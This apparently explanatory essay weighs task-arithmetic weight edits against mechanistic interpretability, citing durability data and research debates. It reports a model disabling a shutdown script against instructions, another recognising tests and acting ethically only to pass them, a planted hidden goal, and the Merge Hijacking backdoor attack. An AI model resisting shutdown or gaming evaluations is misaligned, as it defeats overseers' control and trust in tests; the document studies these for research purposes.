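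The table gives the average length of the answers in tokens when the prompt asked for a very brief summary.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
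| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

All five models kept the effect after reinforcement learning. When Glass and colleagues gave the unedited models the same reinforcement learning, those models' answers averaged 95.9 tokens, compared with 59.4 for the edited models. After training on examples, the three Llama models stayed brief, but Qwen lost about 70% of the effect and SOLAR lost all of it.

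The edit was still in the weights. To measure this, Glass and colleagues calculated how far the weights' strength along the edited direction had moved back towards its original value:

recovery = (strength after training − strength after the edit) / (original strength − strength after the edit)

If the edit raised the strength from 1.0 to 1.5 and later training lowered it to 1.498, recovery would be 0.002/0.5 = 0.4%. Recovery averaged 0.4% across their experiments, with a maximum of 0.79%. The strength could stay the same while the pattern of weights behind it changed back, so they also compared the later weight changes with the original pattern. The two were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.071.

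Later training therefore seems to work around the edit instead of reversing it. Hase and colleagues gave a similar explanation for facts, in which a change in one part of a network overrides information from another. Glass and colleagues think the outcome depends on how strongly the new training pushes against the edited behaviour. Their second edit fits this idea. Training on example answers removed 69% of its effect on average, although only about 0.1% of the answers directly opposed it. Reinforcement learning, which opposed it less directly, removed 2%. The two kinds of training also used different data and settings, so the gap can't be attributed to the type of training alone.

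These experiments used steering edits, and task vectors may be more or less durable. An engineer who inspected only the edited direction in SOLAR would find the change almost intact and could easily conclude that the model still gave short answers. The only way to know whether an edit still works is to test the model's behaviour again after each round of training.

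## Does success without mechanistic understanding make that understanding less valuable for editing?

Methods that use knowledge of a network's components have so far done only slightly better than methods that use the weights alone. One might conclude that people who edit models need little mechanistic understanding. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes a broader version of this view under the heading "Analysis is overrated". On this view, AI is a branch of engineering, in which concrete results matter more than understanding.

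Potts rejects the view but gives one of the best examples supporting it. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. People noticed this in its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed the problem by changing the late stages of training and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). As far as the public knows, nobody traced the flattery to a circuit or particular weights.

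Potts discusses AI in general, but one can reconstruct the argument for weight edits in three steps:

1. People can foresee the results of task arithmetic.
2. They can do this without knowing which components produce the behaviour.
3. Therefore, knowing the components would add little to editing.

The first two steps show that mechanistic understanding isn't necessary, but it could still be useful. People bred better crops for thousands of years without knowing genetics, and genetics later helped them breed better ones. To reach the conclusion, a sceptic also has to assume that the foreseeable results are the ones that matter, that task arithmetic covers the edits people want, and that knowledge of a model's components wouldn't improve those edits.

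### Are the foreseeable results the ones that matter?

People are best at predicting the direction of the change they intend. Anyone who edits a model for others to use also needs to know what else will change, and the published forecasts of merges don't cover that. In Song and Zheng's example, an engineer who subtracts a task vector made from biased text can expect less bias. But the model may use some of the same associations to answer factual questions about gender, so the edit could make those answers worse. The engineer can't predict this from the task vector's length or its angle to other vectors.

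Ordinary tests can miss such damage too. Song and Zheng cite a 2024 evaluation that tested whether merged models could combine abilities from different source models. Many of the gains reported for merging methods shrank or disappeared in that evaluation. For instance, a merge of a Japanese model and a mathematics model might pass a separate test of each skill but fail at mathematics problems written in Japanese.

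Some failures are deliberate. In an attack called Merge Hijacking, which Song and Zheng also describe, an attacker publishes a model built to plant a backdoor in any merge that includes it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. An engineer could predict the merged model's average accuracy perfectly without knowing that the backdoor exists.

Even accidental failures are hard to find if they are rare. Suppose a merged model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000. A test with 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and an engineer would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of finding it. These figures assume that the test requests resemble those of real users, but test requests are unlikely to resemble an attacker's trigger.

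The sceptic can answer that mechanistic methods have the same problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of more than 200 papers, conclude that edits based on mechanistic knowledge often lack robustness and predictability. They cite a case in which changing a very small number of neurons substantially damaged a model's general language ability. This is a fair answer about current methods, but it shows only that both kinds of editor have to look for side effects. It doesn't support the assumption that the foreseeable results are enough, which is reasonable for a model with one narrow job that is easy to test, but much less so for a general assistant.

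### Does arithmetic cover the edits people want?

Task arithmetic still requires training, because someone must first fine-tune a model on a behaviour to make its task vector. Applying a single vector at full strength saves no training, since the result is the fine-tuned model itself. The saving comes from reusing vectors in different combinations. After eight training runs, Ilharco and colleagues had eight CLIP vectors that they could combine in 255 ways, counting every choice of one or more.

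Reuse helps less when every edit is different. To correct single facts, Rahamim and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each one. ROME and activation steering, both inspired by interpretability, avoid this training, but they still need examples or a precise statement of the desired change.

Task arithmetic is harder to apply to a behaviour that nobody has noticed, because an engineer can't collect training examples of it. A tool for exploring a network's internals might help by revealing what needs editing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks in full. Nanda criticises sparse autoencoders but credits them with uncovering unexpected things inside models, including a hidden goal that researchers had planted through fine-tuning. Once an engineer knows about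 such a goal, subtraction might be a good way to weaken it.

Sharkey and colleagues argue that altering a piece of knowledge is harder than deleting it, because the editor has to isolate the mechanism responsible and know how to modify it. They add that knowledge may belong to large, overlapping mechanisms that nobody can separate cleanly. If so, precise edits will be difficult with or without mechanistic understanding, and better understanding would mainly show which edits are unrealistic.

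Task arithmetic is therefore well suited to adding and rebalancing skills for which training data exist. That covers much of what companies use merging for, but editing also includes other kinds of changes.

### Would knowing the components improve on arithmetic?

The evidence against the value of mechanistic understanding is strongest for editing, at least for current methods. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering language models. Sharkey and colleagues report that interpretability methods that remove knowledge by changing activations have not yet matched other unlearning methods.

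The DeepMind team had similar results. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would perform better on unfamiliar data. The team wrote that this prediction seems to have been mostly false, and also reported poor results on unlearning.

Better understanding might still improve editing. Sharkey and colleagues treat the flaws in ROME as a sign that researchers have not yet found the right components to change. They may be right, but any failed edit could be explained this way, so the claim needs a test that it could fail. The small code models of Gao and colleagues would suit such a test because researchers understand some of their circuits unusually well. Researchers could change how a model closes quotation marks by altering the known circuit, make the same change with a task vector, and compare the side effects.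 If the circuit edit had no fewer side effects, incomplete understanding would be a much less convincing explanation for the flaws in methods like ROME.

Potts writes that doubting that AI needs scientific theories is like epidemiologists denying that they need genetics, or structural engineers denying that they need models of wind shear. Theory has already transformed those fields, so the comparisons show that it can transform a practical field, but they don't show whether circuits will be the useful theory for weight edits.

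### Can cheap testing replace explanation?

A sceptic can also say that explanation is unnecessary when trial and error is quick. A researcher takes a day or so to work out one circuit, even in a model designed to be easy to interpret. In that time, an engineer can build and briefly test dozens of merges.

An investigation by the DeepMind team supports this answer, although it involved no weight edit. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated that shutdown came first, it always complied. They had considered methods that examine the network's internals, but these were resource-intensive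 and turned out to be unnecessary.

A second case in the same post, by contrast, suggests that mechanistic understanding is valuable. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. More tests of the same kind would have given the same false reassurance. The researchers used their knowledge of the model's internals to correct a test that an editor would otherwise have relied on.

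Forecasts based on earlier merges have a related weakness. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which can be justified only by outside evidence such as the oracle's past success. A formula fitted to merges of image models may keep working on similar merges, but its past success is weak evidence that it will work on a new kind of task or model. For example, the effect of overlap between weight changes had one sign in fine-tuned image models and the opposite sign in randomly changed language models.

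Sharkey and colleagues go further and call accurate prediction in new situations "arguably impossible" without understanding a model's internals, which is too strong as a general claim. Ilharco and colleagues could expect each new subtraction to weaken its target task, and it did for all eight tasks in their largest image model. But such forecasts are coarse, and the tasks were of a familiar kind. The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues studied let them predict something more specific, that the model would make mistakes on very long lists. Someone could have found these mistakes without the circuit, but it gave the researchers a reason to look for them.

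A mechanistic explanation helps with new situations only if it still holds in them. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that current methods for finding circuits often need a lot of human work and don't generalise reliably across prompts, tasks or models. The sceptic can therefore raise the objection about unfamiliar cases against circuits too.

If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model fail. Potts would also invest in interpretability for the long term, expecting these behavioural tests to break down as the stakes rise and more people try to defeat them.

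### What interpretability researchers expect

Mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly describe better editing as a future benefit. Sharkey and colleagues anticipate "more surgical model editing techniques" as understanding improves, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says that mechanistic interpretability "may enable" controlled and interpretable edits. Sharkey and colleagues also suggest that better understanding could help people combine the parameters of different models, and cite the model soups of Wortsman and colleagues as an example of such combination. Those soups worked without mechanistic understanding, so it is unclear how much that understanding would add.

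Orgad and colleagues hope for fixes that remove an unwanted behaviour, preserve everything else and require fewer resources than retraining. They call such fixes "not yet fully practical" and accept that many lines of research lack decisive evidence of an advantage over other methods. They recommend comparing interpretability methods with other approaches as well as with one another. For instance, a researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder to make a model refuse harmful requests should check whether a well-chosen prompt or a small adapter would work better.

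DeepMind's team similarly concluded that researchers should try simple methods first and add complexity only when those fail. The team says that interpretability's practical successes so far have come from very incomplete understanding, and that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. One commenter on the team's post objected that choosing projects this way steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks the field already does too much curiosity-driven work.

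*Locate, Steer, and Improve* gives a more optimistic assessment of mechanistic edits and counts task vectors as one way of steering a model. It groups them with activation steering under "vector arithmetic", which it rates as needing few resources and having moderate side effects. It rates training only selected components as needing more resources, but as stronger and having fewer side effects.

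These ratings are weak evidence against task arithmetic because the survey describes vector arithmetic as usually temporary and sensitive to prompt wording, which fits activation steering but not a permanent change to the weights. The survey also proposes comparing different edits to the same located features. That would show how best to use knowledge of the features, but not whether the knowledge was worth acquiring. Testing that requires a comparison with methods that don't use the knowledge, as Orgad and colleagues propose.

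### What grain of understanding does an editor need?

People who merge models arguably already rely on coarse claims about what happens inside them. For example, they expect a shared base to keep corresponding neurons in the same places. The sceptical argument leaves out this middle ground between knowing the circuits and knowing nothing. Song and Zheng cite a 2023 result that two models joined by a straight line of low loss must use similar mechanisms, so an engineer can learn from a successful average that two models work alike without learning how either one works.

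*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) says that a satisfactory mechanistic explanation needs a "what", the algorithm the network carries out, and a "where", the parts of the network that carry it out. These two requirements give a way to compare coarse and fine accounts, and the table applies them to four kinds of account.

| Account | What it claims | "What" and "where" | Use in editing |
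| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight disentanglement | Each task vector changes outputs only on its own task's inputs | Neither | Checking whether two vectors interfere |
| Task-feature specialisation | Different tasks use different features | Separate places, but not which ones | Designing fine-tuning that keeps tasks apart |
| Component scores | Certain heads and neurons are most active on a task | Where, but not what | Filtering a task vector |
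| Circuit | Certain components carry out certain steps | Both | Changing one step, or predicting an untested failure |

Weight disentanglement is barely a claim about internals, because it is defined only in terms of weights and outputs. Liu and colleagues say it describes the desired outcome without explaining what causes it. They want to know the cause because, without it, nobody can deliberately choose or design a base model that will be easy to edit. Their own proposal, task-feature specialisation, is a claim about internals, and it led them to the OrthoReg penalty. OrthoReg's gains don't prove the theory, but they show that a coarse idea about internals can lead to a better edit before anyone has found a circuit.

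Whether the theories behind merging count as mechanistic understanding depends partly on the definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term for explanations that follow the causal steps through the network without gaps, as distinct from general laws and statistical patterns. The theories don't meet this standard, so a sceptic can say that editing has succeeded without mechanistic understanding. But that conclusion is narrow, because coarser knowledge of the network's internals could still be valuable.

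*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) points out that nobody would study machine intelligence atom by atom, and that abstraction is often an advantage in science. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right level of detail depends on the goal, since a crude intervention requires less precision than a guarantee about a model's behaviour.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) shows that when researchers judge a circuit without looking at its individual connections, many different sets of connections can pass as one faithful circuit. Researchers therefore overclaim if they treat any one set as the explanation. The differences between sets may not matter to someone who wants to weaken a behaviour, because a test will show whether the edit worked well enough. They matter more to someone who wants to eliminate the behaviour, since disabling one set could leave another that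 also produces it.

The most demanding editor would want to show that a model no longer contains any mechanism for a task such as helping to make a biological weapon. Sharkey and colleagues think researchers might be able to support a limited version of this claim if they could identify all of a network's components, even with only basic descriptions of what each one does. A mathematical proof about a large model's behaviour would take far more understanding than anyone has now. Subtracting a task vector and testing the result can't show that the mechanism is gone or prove how the model will behave, however well the edit seems to work.
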